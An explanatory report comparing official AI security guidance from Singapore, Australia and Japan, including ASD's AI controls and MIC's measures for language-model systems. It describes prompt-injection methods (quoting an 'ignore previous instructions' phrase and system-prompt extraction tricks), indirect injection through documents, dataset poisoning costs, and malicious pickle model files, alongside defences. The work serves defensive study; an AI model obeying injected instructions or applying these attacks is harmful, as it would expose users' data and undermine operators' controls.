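The second control is the weakest. It relies on the system prompt, the operator's standing instruction to the model, which a prompt injection can override. Loh's table describes this prompt as a guardrail, but OWASP's 2025 list for language models, which Wong presented later in the same meeting, warns against using it as a security control and recommends guardrails that work independently of the model. The chatbot has one in the gateway, so it does not depend on the prompt alone. But a team that ticked "Yes" for hardening and did nothing else would have very little protection.

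To guard against denial of service, the chatbot limits the rate of requests. This stops a flood of requests, but a few that each take a lot of computation could still get through, so the team would also need to limit the length of inputs and answers. OWASP's list recommends timeouts and resource limits as well as rate limits.

In the fourth step, the owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The team took the chatbot's documents from official websites, so if they are all public, a successful injection would mostly produce false or embarrassing answers. Many owners could reasonably accept that, provided someone reads the logs often enough to catch a pattern. If the chatbot could look up customers' accounts, a log review would come too late, because the attacker would already have the data. The owner would then need to check answers before the system sends them, or restrict the model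 to the logged-in customer's account.

### The 2024 consultation

CSA published drafts of both documents on 31 July 2024 and accepted comments until 15 September. It asked international partners, industry, academics and the public whether the material was comprehensive, effective and practical. It received 28 submissions, which it describes as coming from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations. BSA, a trade association of software companies, announced its submission in *Singapore* (2024). By CSA's description, most of the comments came from organisations that sell AI and security products or represent people who work with them. Such respondents know which controls are workable, but they also have some interest in keeping those controls optional. Nothing in CSA's account suggests that they had to argue for this, since the draft was already voluntary.

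CSA says the feedback made the advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards, but it does not list the changes. According to a law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Proposed Guidelines to Secure AI Systems* (2024), the draft had the same four steps, five stages and fourteen guidelines as the final version, under the same headings. Any changes to the Guidelines were therefore in the wording beneath the headings. The Companion Guide may have changed more, because CSA designed it for practitioners to contribute to.

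For the final documents, CSA drew on NIST's Risk Management Framework, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list of machine-learning risks, as well as the November 2023 guidelines. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both the Guidelines and the Companion Guide among its references.

### Whether voluntary advice can be checked

An auditor will have trouble failing the electricity company under the Guidelines. The company should "consider" the security trade-offs between models, and it "may wish" to log inputs. It can meet the first provision by discussing the trade-offs, and it can comply with the second without logging anything. A customer comparing two suppliers can't learn much from the fact that both follow the Guidelines, because one may have adopted forty controls and the other four.

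CSA says it left out required controls because AI has diverse uses and AI security changes quickly. Loh's chatbot illustrates the first reason. Controls over who may see which document hardly matter if the chatbot draws only on public documents, but they are essential if it is connected to a company's internal files. Wong gave the example of an intern who asks an assistant for a sample financial report based on the latest one the finance chief approved. A fixed list of controls would either create unnecessary work for the public chatbot or leave the internal one exposed.

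This is a good argument against imposing every control on everyone, but a weaker one against having any requirements. The Companion Guide is a single list, and it accommodates different uses because owners can mark a control as not applicable. Requiring owners to complete the list and justify each "No" and "NA" would allow for the same diversity and give an auditor something to examine. Requirements can also apply to only one class of system. Loh's review of foreign documents included a Chinese draft with prescriptive requirements for domestic providers of generative AI, including thresholds and categories of data for filtering harmful content.

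The pace of change is a stronger reason for caution, because a law requiring a particular filter could keep companies paying for it after it stopped being useful. But some measures in the Guidelines are unlikely to become outdated. Access controls, version records, an incident plan and secure disposal were good practice before language models existed, and CSA could require them without predicting future attacks.

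An owner who follows the voluntary method properly produces a risk assessment, a ranking, a completed checklist and a decision about residual risk. An auditor can use these records to check whether the owner carried out the measures it chose, but not whether those measures were enough, because CSA sets no minimum. A voluntary approach is probably reasonable for low-risk systems, since a compulsory audit could cost more than the harm it prevents. It is harder to defend for a system that handles medical records or helps run a power grid.

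CSA seems to accept some of this. Loh described further work on technical references and standards, developed with industry and foreign partners, and on controls for higher-risk uses, adapted to the requirements of particular sectors. Companies that want an outside assessment can seek CSA's certification marks, a separate scheme. In the meantime, a buyer can make the Companion Guide enforceable by contract. The electricity company could require its supplier to provide a completed checklist with evidence for each "Yes", and to report any control it later drops.

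## Australia's advice on data and suppliers, and its rules for government systems

CSA left owners in Singapore to choose their own controls, and ASD's advice in Australia on training data and AI suppliers is also voluntary. ASD also maintains the *Information security manual*, which government policy requires federal agencies to apply. Since June 2024 it has added about 30 controls on AI to the manual.

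### Training data, May 2025

ASD jointly published *AI Data Security* on 23 May 2025 with the NSA, CISA and the FBI from the United States, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies take six lifecycle stages from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying and validating it, deployment, and operation and monitoring. Of the three areas of risk they describe, problems in the data supply chain can arise at any stage, malicious changes to data become possible once an organisation starts collecting it, and data drift matters only after deployment.

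The agencies also want organisations to verify a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. This advice fills the gap in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* about learning from users.

Three of the paper's ten recommended practices help an organisation find out whether anyone has tampered with a dataset. Suppose the electricity company has collected 50,000 past conversations to train its customer assistant. It computes and stores a cryptographic hash of the file so that it can later detect a change to even a single phone number. But an intruder who can rewrite the file may also be able to replace the stored hash.

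A digital signature deals with that problem. An employee signs the dataset with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. The agencies want the original data signed, and every revision signed by the person who made it. They recommend signature methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer.

The third practice is to keep a provenance record, a log of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed database that lets staff add entries but not erase them. If the assistant starts recommending an unfamiliar payment line, the company can trace the line's number to a batch of conversations and to whoever added them. The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run and abandoning the run if the check fails.

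All three practices can reveal changes made after the company accepted the data, but they can't show whether the data was false from the start. A fraudster could contact customer service a hundred times and mention a false payment line in each conversation. The resulting records would have correct hashes, valid signatures and an accurate history. To catch the false records, the company would have to examine their content, for example by looking for statistical anomalies or checking payment numbers against its own list. The agencies recommend both anomaly detection and cross-checking but give no thresholds for either.

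### The price of poisoning a public dataset

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The curator does not keep the pictures, so everyone who uses the list downloads them from the original websites. If a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. This attack is called split-view poisoning. ASD and its partners report that an attacker could often buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset effectively for about US$1,000, and for as little as US$60 in the case of COYO-700M.

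Frontrunning poisoning targets datasets copied from a changing source at known times. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month. An attacker who edits a page shortly before the snapshot can get false text into the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page an hour later. The agencies report that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

These figures come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues that the agencies cite. They are estimates of what an attacker could do and don't measure how often anyone has done it. The dollar amounts are the price of controlling some of the pictures, and the agencies do not report what share of a dataset an attacker would control for that price or how a model trained on it would behave. The prices are still low enough that planners cannot assume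 only a wealthy state could afford such an attack.

The best defence against split-view poisoning is for curators to publish a hash of every item, so that users can discard any download that does not match. However, pictures that a website has merely recompressed will also fail the check. The agencies suggest preventing frontrunning by taking snapshots in random order, or by freezing edits until reviewers have looked at them. They acknowledge that reviewers may miss subtle edits that look valid to a person but affect a model.

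Data crawled from the open web is harder to protect, because no curator has recorded an original version to compare it with. One possible check is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for such checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

Most companies, including the electricity company, buy a model that someone else has trained. The agencies advise them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it in good faith. The agencies concede that filtering data on this scale is still a research problem and call it "a best-effort endeavor". They would also like suppliers to describe their filtering methods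 and provide test results, which would give a buyer more information than the certificate.

### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

The agencies' chapter on maliciously modified data also covers several problems that can arise without an attacker, such as missing records about how data was collected, statistical bias and accidental duplicates. For deliberate poisoning, the agencies recommend cleaning the data before every round of training. They also suggest adding more good data to outnumber the bad examples, which works only if there are few bad examples and the model has not yet been trained.

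The operator of a running system may see its accuracy fall without knowing why. ASD and its partners suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change probably means drift, while abrupt change more likely means that someone is interfering. Their own first example of drift does not fit this rule, because a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres changes the model's inputs overnight. An attacker could also cause gradual change by adding a few poisoned examples each week. The electricity company should therefore treat the speed of a change as a reason to investigate, and use the provenance record to find the cause.

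### Five kinds of supplier risk, October 2025

ASD's paper of 16 October 2025 covers data and the other things an AI project takes from outside sources. ASD addressed it to organisations and staff who develop or deploy AI systems and components, according to the *Australia* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital policies.

The first part covers data, where the main security risks are poisoning, low-quality datasets and the exposure of training data. ASD recommends standardised collection, careful review and verification. The second part covers models. An attacker can hide code in a model file or tamper with the model's behaviour, so ASD recommends secure file formats and reproducible builds, which let someone else repeat the process and confirm that it gives the same result. Reproducible builds work better for software than for large models, because few buyers could afford to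 repeat a supplier's training.

The third part covers the software around the model. A flaw in a widely used AI library could expose every application that depends on it, and the main controls are continuous auditing and malware scanning. The fourth part covers infrastructure and hardware. The most useful control in Digital Policy Alert's summary of this part is network segmentation. If the electricity company keeps its training servers on a separate network, an intruder who takes over one of them cannot move straight to the billing system.

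The last part covers third-party services. A customer that uses a model only through the supplier's interface cannot scan the model's files or inspect the servers, so ASD recommends assessing such suppliers carefully and putting safeguards in the contract. For instance, the electricity company could require its supplier to report break-ins and announce changes to the model in advance.

### A model file that runs code

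In an example of the attack on model files, the electricity company wants a small model to sort customer messages by topic, and an engineer finds one in a public repository. The file uses pickle, a format Python programs commonly use to save data. It contains the model's parameters and instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker has copied a popular model, added an instruction to download and start a program, and uploaded the altered copy under a similar name.

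The engineer's computer carries out these instructions as it loads the file, before anyone has given the model a message to sort. The attacker's program runs with the engineer's permissions and could copy the passwords for the customer database. The model then works normally, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

Several controls in ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026), a chapter of the *Information security manual*, could interrupt this attack:

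| Control | What it does in this case | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2086: verify the model's source and integrity | Shows that the upload did not come from the real publisher | A real publisher that is itself malicious or compromised |
| ISM-2027: check a signature or hash before importing files | Reveals changes to a genuine file | A malicious file with a matching hash from the attacker |
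| ISM-2026: scan files for malicious content | Finds instructions that the scanner recognises | Instructions that the attacker has disguised |
| ISM-2072: store models in a non-executable format | Removes the means of running code on loading | A model whose parameters produce bad answers |

The last control is the strongest against this particular attack because it does not depend on recognising the attacker or the code. The Safetensors format, for example, stores the parameters without any instructions to run. If a model is available only as a pickle file, someone usually has to load it once to convert it, which would run the attacker's code. The engineer should therefore convert it on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection.

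A safe format does not make the model itself trustworthy. The attacker could instead have trained it to mark every message that mentions a certain phone number as "resolved", so that complaints about a fraud never reach staff. The company would have to test and monitor the model to look for that kind of behaviour.

### Operational technology, December 2025

In December 2025, ASD and CISA published principles with partner agencies on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power switching and water treatment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. A wrong command to a substation could cut off power to a hospital or injure a worker. ASD's *March 2026 changes* (2026) added to the manual related principles that apply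 with or without AI. Under these principles, operators should isolate this equipment from office systems and outside networks, allow only authorised and monitored connections, and ensure that security measures do not endanger people. If the electricity company wanted a cloud-based model to predict equipment faults, it could approve an outbound connection for sensor readings and allow no commands to come back.

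### AI controls in the *Information security manual*

ASD updates the manual every three months. The first two AI controls date from ASD's *June 2024 Changes* (2024). The current edition, which ASD (2026) published on 3 September 2026, contains at least 27 controls for protecting AI systems or governing their use. The table shortens their wording.

| Control | What the organisation should do | Added | Revised |
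|---|---|---|---|
| ISM-1924 | Have generative AI applications evaluate users' prompts for adversarial inputs | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| ISM-2072 | Store models in a non-executable format that does not allow arbitrary code execution | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| ISM-2074 | Develop, implement and maintain a usage policy for general-purpose AI | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2084 | Document models, system designs, uses and security risks in model and system cards or similar records | December 2025 | June 2026 |
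| ISM-2085 | Prevent exposure of a model's exact confidence scores | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| ISM-2086 | Verify the source and integrity of models, structures and weights | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2087 | Verify the source and integrity of training data | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2088 | Use validation techniques to ensure that training data is reliable and accurate | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2089 | Monitor model performance and investigate anomalies | December 2025 | |
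| ISM-2090 | Limit the rate of queries to models | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2091 | Enforce resource limits for models | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2092 | Enforce fine-grained permissions for AI applications | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2093 | Restrict AI applications' access to sensitive data by role | December 2025 | |
| ISM-2094 | Filter content to detect and block sensitive data exposure and improper output | December 2025 | |
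| ISM-2095 | Forbid staff who use private devices for certain sensitive work to give unapproved AI agents access | March 2026 | |
| ISM-2103 | Obtain data owners' informed and explicit consent before using organisational data to train or improve models | March 2026 | |
| ISM-2112 | Disable direct access to external public data sources for AI applications that process classified data | June 2026 | |
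| ISM-2113 | Require human approval before AI applications take sensitive or high-impact actions | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| ISM-2114 | Set baselines for AI applications' behaviour and performance, and monitor for deviations | June 2026 | |
| ISM-2123 | Securely delete a chat's prompts and outputs when someone removes the chat | June 2026 | |
| ISM-2133 | Give each AI agent a unique identity, separate from those of staff and other agents | September 2026 | |
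| ISM-2134 | Maintain and regularly verify a register of AI agents | September 2026 | |
| ISM-2135 | Record each agent's identifier, owner, purpose, identities, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data access | September 2026 | |
| ISM-2156 | Restrict agents to the minimum tools, functions and permissions for their purpose | September 2026 | |
| ISM-2157 | Limit agents' tools to what both the user's access and the agent's task allow | September 2026 | |
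| ISM-2158 | Treat external content that agents retrieve as untrusted, and stop it from overriding instructions or permissions | September 2026 | |
| ISM-2159 | Centrally log agents' tool use, external requests and outputs | September 2026 | |

Most of these are in the chapter on software development. ASD's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) covers AI applications that staff use on their workstations, *Guidelines for system access* (2026) covers the identities of agents, and *Guidelines for personnel security* (2026) contains the control on a usage policy. In March 2026 ASD also added a general principle, GOV-08, which makes an organisation's board or executive committee accountable for keeping AI secure, controllable and under human supervision.

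Three other controls, all from June 2026, concern the use of AI for cyber defence. Under ISM-2117, in ASD's *Guidelines for security assurance* (2026), organisations use suitable AI models to help detect security events. Under ISM-2122, they use them to help test software. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, ISM-2119 covers vulnerability assessments and penetration tests. IDM contributor Ghaith Kayed notes that ASD has not explained what makes a model "suitable".

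### What ASD changed or withdrew

ISM-1923, one of ASD's first two AI controls, required developers to mitigate OWASP's Top 10 risks for applications built on large language models. ASD's *December 2025 changes* (2025) removed it and introduced twelve of the agency's own controls, several of them grouped under OWASP's category names, such as "excessive agency" and "unbounded consumption". An auditor can now examine each measure separately, and the requirements no longer change whenever OWASP revises its list.

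The other early control, ISM-1924, originally called for developers to measure the "perplexity" of users' prompts, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. Some attackers add a string of near-random characters that makes a model ignore its safety rules. Such strings have very high perplexity, but malicious instructions in ordinary English do not. ASD's *September 2025 changes* (2025) broadened the control to cover all generative AI and any unintended behaviour. The current wording, which no longer mentions perplexity, is less likely to go out of date but gives developers no method to follow.

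The most important revision is to ISM-2113. ASD first recommended that AI applications flag actions that the organisation had defined as risky. ASD's *September 2026 changes* (2026) replaced this with human approval for any "sensitive or high-impact" action. ASD's examples include changing privileges, disabling security controls, committing money and sending data outside the system. The application should show the person what it proposes to do, what it will act on, which data it will disclose and what is likely to happen. ASD suggests asking two people to approve exceptionally serious actions. An agency still has to decide what counts as high-impact, but it can no longer avoid the control by listing few risky actions.

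The revisions to ISM-2072, ISM-2084 and ISM-2085 changed little beyond the wording.

### How well the controls work for audits and for agents

Some of these controls are easy to check. An auditor can test ISM-2085 by sending a query and checking whether the response includes exact confidence scores, which would help an attacker copy the model. For ISM-2072, the auditor can look at the file formats. Other controls set no minimum level. An organisation that allows each user a million queries an hour has a rate limit, but one too high to stop an attacker. ISM-2088 calls for validation of training data but does not specify how much. *AI Data Security* describes suitable methods, and an auditor could use it to judge whether an organisation's checks are adequate.

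The four software controls for agents mainly address indirect prompt injection, which the joint documents of 2023 and 2024 left out. ASD recommends cleaning the content an agent retrieves and separating it clearly from the system's instructions, but warns that neither step can eliminate the problem. The other controls therefore limit the damage an agent can do if an injection succeeds.

ISM-2157 limits an AI agent to the smaller of two sets of permissions, the user's and those authorised for the agent's task. Suppose an official at a benefits agency can open 10,000 case files and asks an agent to summarise one, and the agent is authorised to open only that file for the task. If the file contains a hidden instruction to collect other people's bank details, the agent has no permission to open their files.

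ASD wrote ISM-2158 for "agentic" applications, and ISM-1924 covers only the prompts that users type. Documents fetched by an assistant that takes no actions, like the electricity company's, may therefore fall outside both controls. The manual's general rules on checking input still apply, but they are a weak defence against prompt injection, so the company would do well to follow ISM-2158 anyway.

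Many older controls now apply to agents too. ASD says its rules on identifying and monitoring users also cover non-human users, and in September 2026 it changed "users" to "human users" in 37 controls that make sense only for people. An agency should therefore disable an agent's access after 45 days of inactivity, as it would an employee's. The register makes this practical because staff can create agents quickly and outside the usual approval process, so the agency may not otherwise know which agents exist.

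Under ISM-2123 an agency deletes a conversation's prompts and outputs when someone removes the chat, but under ISM-2159 it logs everything an AI agent produces so that the logs can be used in later investigations. IDM points out that copies may also remain in indexes and backups, and that agencies have legal duties to keep records. ASD does not say which control takes priority, so an agency would have to set a retention period for the logs and restrict who can read them.

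### How the manual binds federal agencies

The manual is not legislation, as the consultancy Cybernion's guide *What Is the ISM?* (2026) explains. ASD issues it as its "considered advice". ASD's wording can make this unclear, because it "recommends" each control in its lists of changes, but its *Organisational policies and strategies* calls an AI usage policy "a requirement" of ISM-2074. The controls are recommendations for a private company but closer to requirements for a federal department.

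The difference comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework, the federal government's security policy. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires the heads of departments and many other federal bodies to run them in line with government policy. That includes the framework, which directs these bodies to apply the manual according to risk. The Department of Home Affairs issues a new release every year. The Government Security Committee endorsed the 2026 release, which includes training on the use of AI.

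An agency does not have to adopt every control. The official in charge of a system selects and tailors the controls in consultation with an authorising officer, who decides whether the system may operate. For example, the agency could leave out the rate limit on a model that only three analysts can access, provided the authorising officer accepts the residual risk. Unlike CSA's risk assessment, this process makes a particular official responsible for that decision.

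The framework is stricter about the Essential Eight. Agencies must reach the second of its three maturity levels, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, which reported on a 2026 policy advisory. ASD marks the AI controls as not applicable to the Essential Eight. An agency can therefore reach the required level without adopting any of them, so a good Essential Eight score is weak evidence that its AI systems are secure.

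Agencies must also follow the framework when their staff use public chatbots. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* refers agencies to a separate 2025 policy advisory on entering official information into generative AI. The usage policy under ISM-2074 is a good place to turn that advice into instructions for staff.

The manual affects private suppliers through government contracts. According to Cybernion, the framework requires outsourced and cloud services to be assessed against the manual. A company that sells an AI assistant to a department may therefore have to show an assessor how it stores its models and limits its agents. The electricity company can buy the same product for its own website without asking for that evidence, although it could request a copy of the assessment before it signs.

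## Japan's route from general principles to technical guidelines, 2024 to March 2026

Official advice on securing AI is voluntary for private companies in Japan, as it is in Singapore and Australia. The Japanese government began in April 2024 with general principles for all businesses. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) then published a catalogue of attacks and guides to testing AI systems. In March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) added specific measures for protecting language models.

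### The *AI Guidelines for Business*

MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wrote the *AI Guidelines for Business* for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in their work, including public bodies. The guidelines cover robots and cloud services as well as chatbots. The lawyer Izumi Hayashi (2026), in *生成AIのセキュリティをめぐる議論の現在*, counts ten principles in them, including security, fairness, privacy and transparency.

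The ministries divide businesses into three roles. A developer builds and trains AI models and systems, a provider builds them into a service and supplies it, and a user relies on that service in its own business. Consumers don't fall into any of these roles. The electricity company is a provider because it offers its assistant to customers, but it also does a developer's work when it trains the model further on past conversations. "Provider" has a narrower meaning in Japan than in the joint guidelines of November 2023, which used it for an organisation that does both.

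These roles matter for security because each organisation controls different parts of the system. A provider that uses a model through a supplier's interface usually cannot retrain it to resist attacks, and the developer cannot know which documents or databases each provider will connect to the model.

The guidelines give only an outline of security methods, in an annex. MIC refers readers to its technical guidelines for concrete methods, mainly ones for language models. A company that accepts the security principle still has to decide where to put a filter and which files its AI assistant may open.

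MIC based its technical guidelines on version 1.1 of the general guidelines. The two ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, four days after the technical guidelines came out, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The draft of version 1.2 that MIC put before an expert group in February added a definition of AI agents, but the technical guidelines exclude agents.

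### Japan AISI's guides and catalogue

Japan AISI has published two guides for developers and providers of language models, including models that also handle images. One explains which aspects of safety to evaluate, including security. The other explains red teaming, in which, according to MIC's summary, testers plan attacks from an attacker's point of view, assess the results and use them to reduce the threats. This guide includes an example similar to an internal company chatbot that retrieves documents.

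Japan AISI's catalogue of known attacks and their impacts, first published in March 2025, helps testers decide what to try. Suppose a tester is examining the electricity company's assistant. She chooses indirect prompt injection from the attacks that could come through the document store. She plants an instruction in a test copy of a help article, telling the assistant to give customers a false payment number, and then asks an ordinary question about late bills fifty times. If the false number appears in six answers, the company can look for the check that failed, fix it and have her repeat the test.

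The catalogue and MIC's guidelines differ in terminology, which could confuse someone using both. Japan AISI uses "model poisoning" to mean altering a model's information or its training program. MIC instead describes an attacker who prepares a tampered model and gets a victim to install it. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, and the internet company Rakuten asked for one set of terms. MIC replied that the two attacks differ because its category concerns the supply chain. The same incident could still involve both if an attacker alters a model and then uploads it for others to download.

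### How MIC prepared its guidelines

The cabinet decision of June 2025 gave MIC until the end of March 2026 to publish the guidelines. The ministry set up an AI Security Subcommittee, which met six times between September and December 2025. Its ten members came from organisations including the telecommunications companies NTT and KDDI, the AI developers Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions, an insurance group, a law firm and Waseda University. The subcommittee also heard from Rakuten, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services (AWS) Japan and the software company Cybozu.

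These people knew what developers and providers could realistically do. But none of the members came from a consumer organisation, and a consumer group later became one of the main critics of the draft.

The subcommittee reviewed four foreign documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British-led guidelines of November 2023, OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications and OWASP's paper on threats to AI agents. It summarised the paper on agents in an appendix to its December report, although it had left agents out of the draft guidelines. MIC did not include the appendix in the final guidelines or their annex, so readers have to consult the subcommittee's report for it.

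### Which systems and threats the guidelines cover

MIC published the guidelines on 27 March 2026 for developers and providers, as defined in the *AI Guidelines for Business*. They mainly cover language models and systems that contain them, because organisations already use these widely and threats to them have started to appear. MIC takes its definition of security from Japan AISI's evaluation guide. The aim is to prevent leaks of confidential information through manipulation, as well as unintended system changes or shutdowns.

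The ministry excludes AI agents because the technology is changing too quickly for it to settle on a list of threats and measures. It does cover orchestrators, the coordinating programs that fetch documents and call other systems for a model. In MIC's definitions, an orchestrator follows a plan set in advance, whereas an agent perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and acts autonomously towards a goal.

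MIC concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service, which usually require only a prompt. It describes four ways to write a malicious prompt. The attacker can tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or pose as someone else, such as a security researcher who needs malware. The attacker can also write the instruction in an unusual format, such as character codes or a picture made of text symbols, or disguise it as a different task. For example, a request to label each word of the system prompt as a noun or a verb might reveal the prompt even if a direct request would not. A filter that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would miss most of these attempts.

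The damage depends partly on what the system connects to. In systems where the model writes database queries and the orchestrator runs them, an attacker could get the model to write a query that copies or deletes customer records. An assistant without a database connection could still give false answers or reveal its system prompt.

The guidelines deal more briefly with data poisoning, tampered models and extraction attacks. MIC recommends countering poisoning with safety training, checks on output and checks on where training data came from. It also advises providers to check that a model is trustworthy before adopting it. Providers can make extraction harder by limiting the rate of requests and stopping the system from returning word probabilities.

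### Measures for developers

The table shows which of MIC's main measures apply to the two priority threats.

| Measure | Who applies it | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training and ranking of instructions | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security instructions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on the user's input | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
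| Checks on external data | Provider | | Yes | |
| Checks on output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limits on permissions | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

A measure may exist even where the table has a blank. For example, MIC's annex recommends limiting the length of answers to reduce the effect of denial of service, but the table does not include this measure.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of prompts with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The same methods can teach the model to rank instructions, so that it follows the system prompt when a customer's question or a retrieved document conflicts with it. A determined attacker may still get around this training,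 so some systems will need further protection.

MIC suggests checking the results with Japan AISI's evaluation tool and AnswerCarefully, a dataset from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The institute also released an online game, Ailbreak, to collect attacks on language models. The game gathered more than 58,000 records, including 8,911 successful attacks. That proportion depends on the game and its players, so it is a poor estimate of how often attacks on commercial products succeed. The successful attacks would be more useful as test cases, since real people wrote them.

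The networking company Cisco objected that named tools could soon be out of date and asked MIC to specify what a good testing tool must do. MIC kept the names, explaining that these were the main tools published by Japanese public bodies. A list of requirements would stay current longer, but a small company can start using a named tool the same day.

### System prompts and secrets

A provider cannot usually change how a supplier trained its model, but it can write the system prompt. MIC suggests using the prompt to define the model's role, the rules it must follow, the requests it must refuse and how it should respond to them. In MIC's example, a model answers questions by writing database queries. Under its prompt, the model may use only certain tables, may not change any data and must treat the user's input as data rather than as commands. It replies with a fixed word when someone asks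 for a forbidden operation, so that other software can easily recognise refusals.

These instructions are easy to add, but an attacker can try to override them, so the provider should also assume that the system prompt may leak. MIC advises keeping passwords, access keys and database names out of the prompt. If the electricity company keeps the key to its billing system in a separate program, an attacker who extracts the prompt through an injection won't get the key.

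MIC's draft listed environment variables, which are settings a computer passes to its programs, as one place to store such secrets. The consulting firm PwC pointed out that other programs may be able to read these variables and that they can end up in logs. MIC moved dedicated key-management systems to the top of the list and added that they are preferable where the system's purpose calls for them.

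### Checks on inputs, documents and answers

The annex describes two ways to check a user's input before it reaches the model. A blocklist compares the input with forbidden phrases, such as commands to delete a database table. It is fast and simple, but it can miss attacks that are not on the list. Alternatively, a second language model can check whether the input is malicious. This model can detect a malicious request in unfamiliar wording, but it can also make mistakes and slow the service down. MIC recommends using both methods together and limiting the length of inputs.

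Filters can also block legitimate requests. The Japan Association of New Economy described a trial of a harassment detector that flagged every legitimate exchange about a company's own content. The association asked for filters that companies could adjust, and MIC said it would consider the point in future policy. The electricity company could check for this problem before launch by running a few thousand past questions through its filter and counting how many legitimate ones it rejects.

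Providers should check retrieved documents in a similar way and mark them so that the model can distinguish them from the user's question. In MIC's example, the system puts the question and the external material under separate labels. The system prompt tells the model to use the external material only as supporting information and to ignore any instructions in it. If the developer used a particular format when training the model to rank instructions, MIC advises using the same one.

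An attacker who knows the labels could put a false one inside a document, so the provider should remove any such text before adding its own labels. MIC's example also describes the user's question as trusted, so the labels don't stop a customer who types the attack directly.

Providers can add a trust rating to each external source. MIC suggests a high rating for government announcements and major news organisations, and a low one for claims that appear only on anonymous message boards or social media. The ratings help the model weigh conflicting facts but are less useful against hidden instructions, because an attacker may have broken into a highly rated site.

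A blocklist or a second model can check an answer for personal details, passwords or information about the database before the user sees it. When the model's output operates another tool, the orchestrator can restrict that output to an approved form. For example, a billing tool might accept only an account number and a month, which leaves no field for a deletion command that an attacker got the model to add.

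Some services return word probabilities, which help the operator spot signs of invented information. In MIC's example, a model continuing a sentence that begins "today is" might rate "weather" at 80%, "extreme heat" at 15% and "typhoon" at 5%. A provider that needs to return these probabilities can round them or add small random changes to make them less useful for copying the model.

### Permissions for orchestrators and document stores

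Restricting permissions limits the damage if every filter fails. In one of MIC's examples, a user asks a system to delete all its files, and the model writes the command. The command destroys the system's data if the orchestrator runs with administrator rights, but fails if the orchestrator has only the access it needs for its task.

Databases allow finer limits. The provider can let the orchestrator read records but not change or delete them. Some databases can also restrict access row by row, so the electricity company could let the assistant read only the logged-in customer's account. A malicious prompt might still make the model generate queries for other accounts, but the database would not return those records.

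The provider can also ask the user to confirm an action before the system carries it out. NACS, an association of Japanese consumer advisers, wanted stronger advice on this, especially for connections to outside systems. An individual warned that people who face too many requests stop reading them carefully. MIC revised the annex to recommend confirmation that takes into account how much the action could affect the user. A provider might therefore ask before the system sends data to an unfamiliar website but not before it looks up a tariff.

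Document stores need similar limits. A company can tag each document with the departments and staff grades that may see it, and the system can check those tags against the identity of the person asking. The company can also keep a separate section of the store for each user or group. MIC recommends restricting who can add documents, to make it harder for an attacker to plant one, and checking the store regularly for malicious material.

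The Japan Association of New Economy asked whether an advertising agency with several clients could rely on tags or would need physically separate stores. MIC replied that this depends on the system. Tags are cheaper, but one wrong tag could reveal a client's plans to a competitor, so an agency with highly confidential material has good reason to pay for separate stores.

### Two sample chatbots

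MIC applies the measures to two hypothetical systems. In the first, employees use a chatbot that retrieves internal documents. The attacker is an insider who tries to extract files from the document store or use a file in it for an indirect prompt injection. MIC recommends all the main measures for this system, including permissions for the orchestrator and the store.

The second chatbot serves the public and fetches information from the open internet. MIC expects attackers to try to steal the system prompt, overload the service or influence answers through text hidden in web pages. It recommends the same measures except limits on permissions, presumably because the information is already public.

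The electricity company's assistant has features of both examples, since members of the public can question it and it draws on the company's own documents. It therefore needs the permissions from the first example and protection against denial of service from the second. The company should not copy the second list just because its users are outsiders.

The ministry also recommends ordinary security practices for both kinds of system, including audit logs, limits on request rates and restricted access for developers. It sets no fixed schedule for reviewing these measures. A provider might review them when it changes the model or trains it again, for example, but it also has to weigh the cost against the system's purpose.

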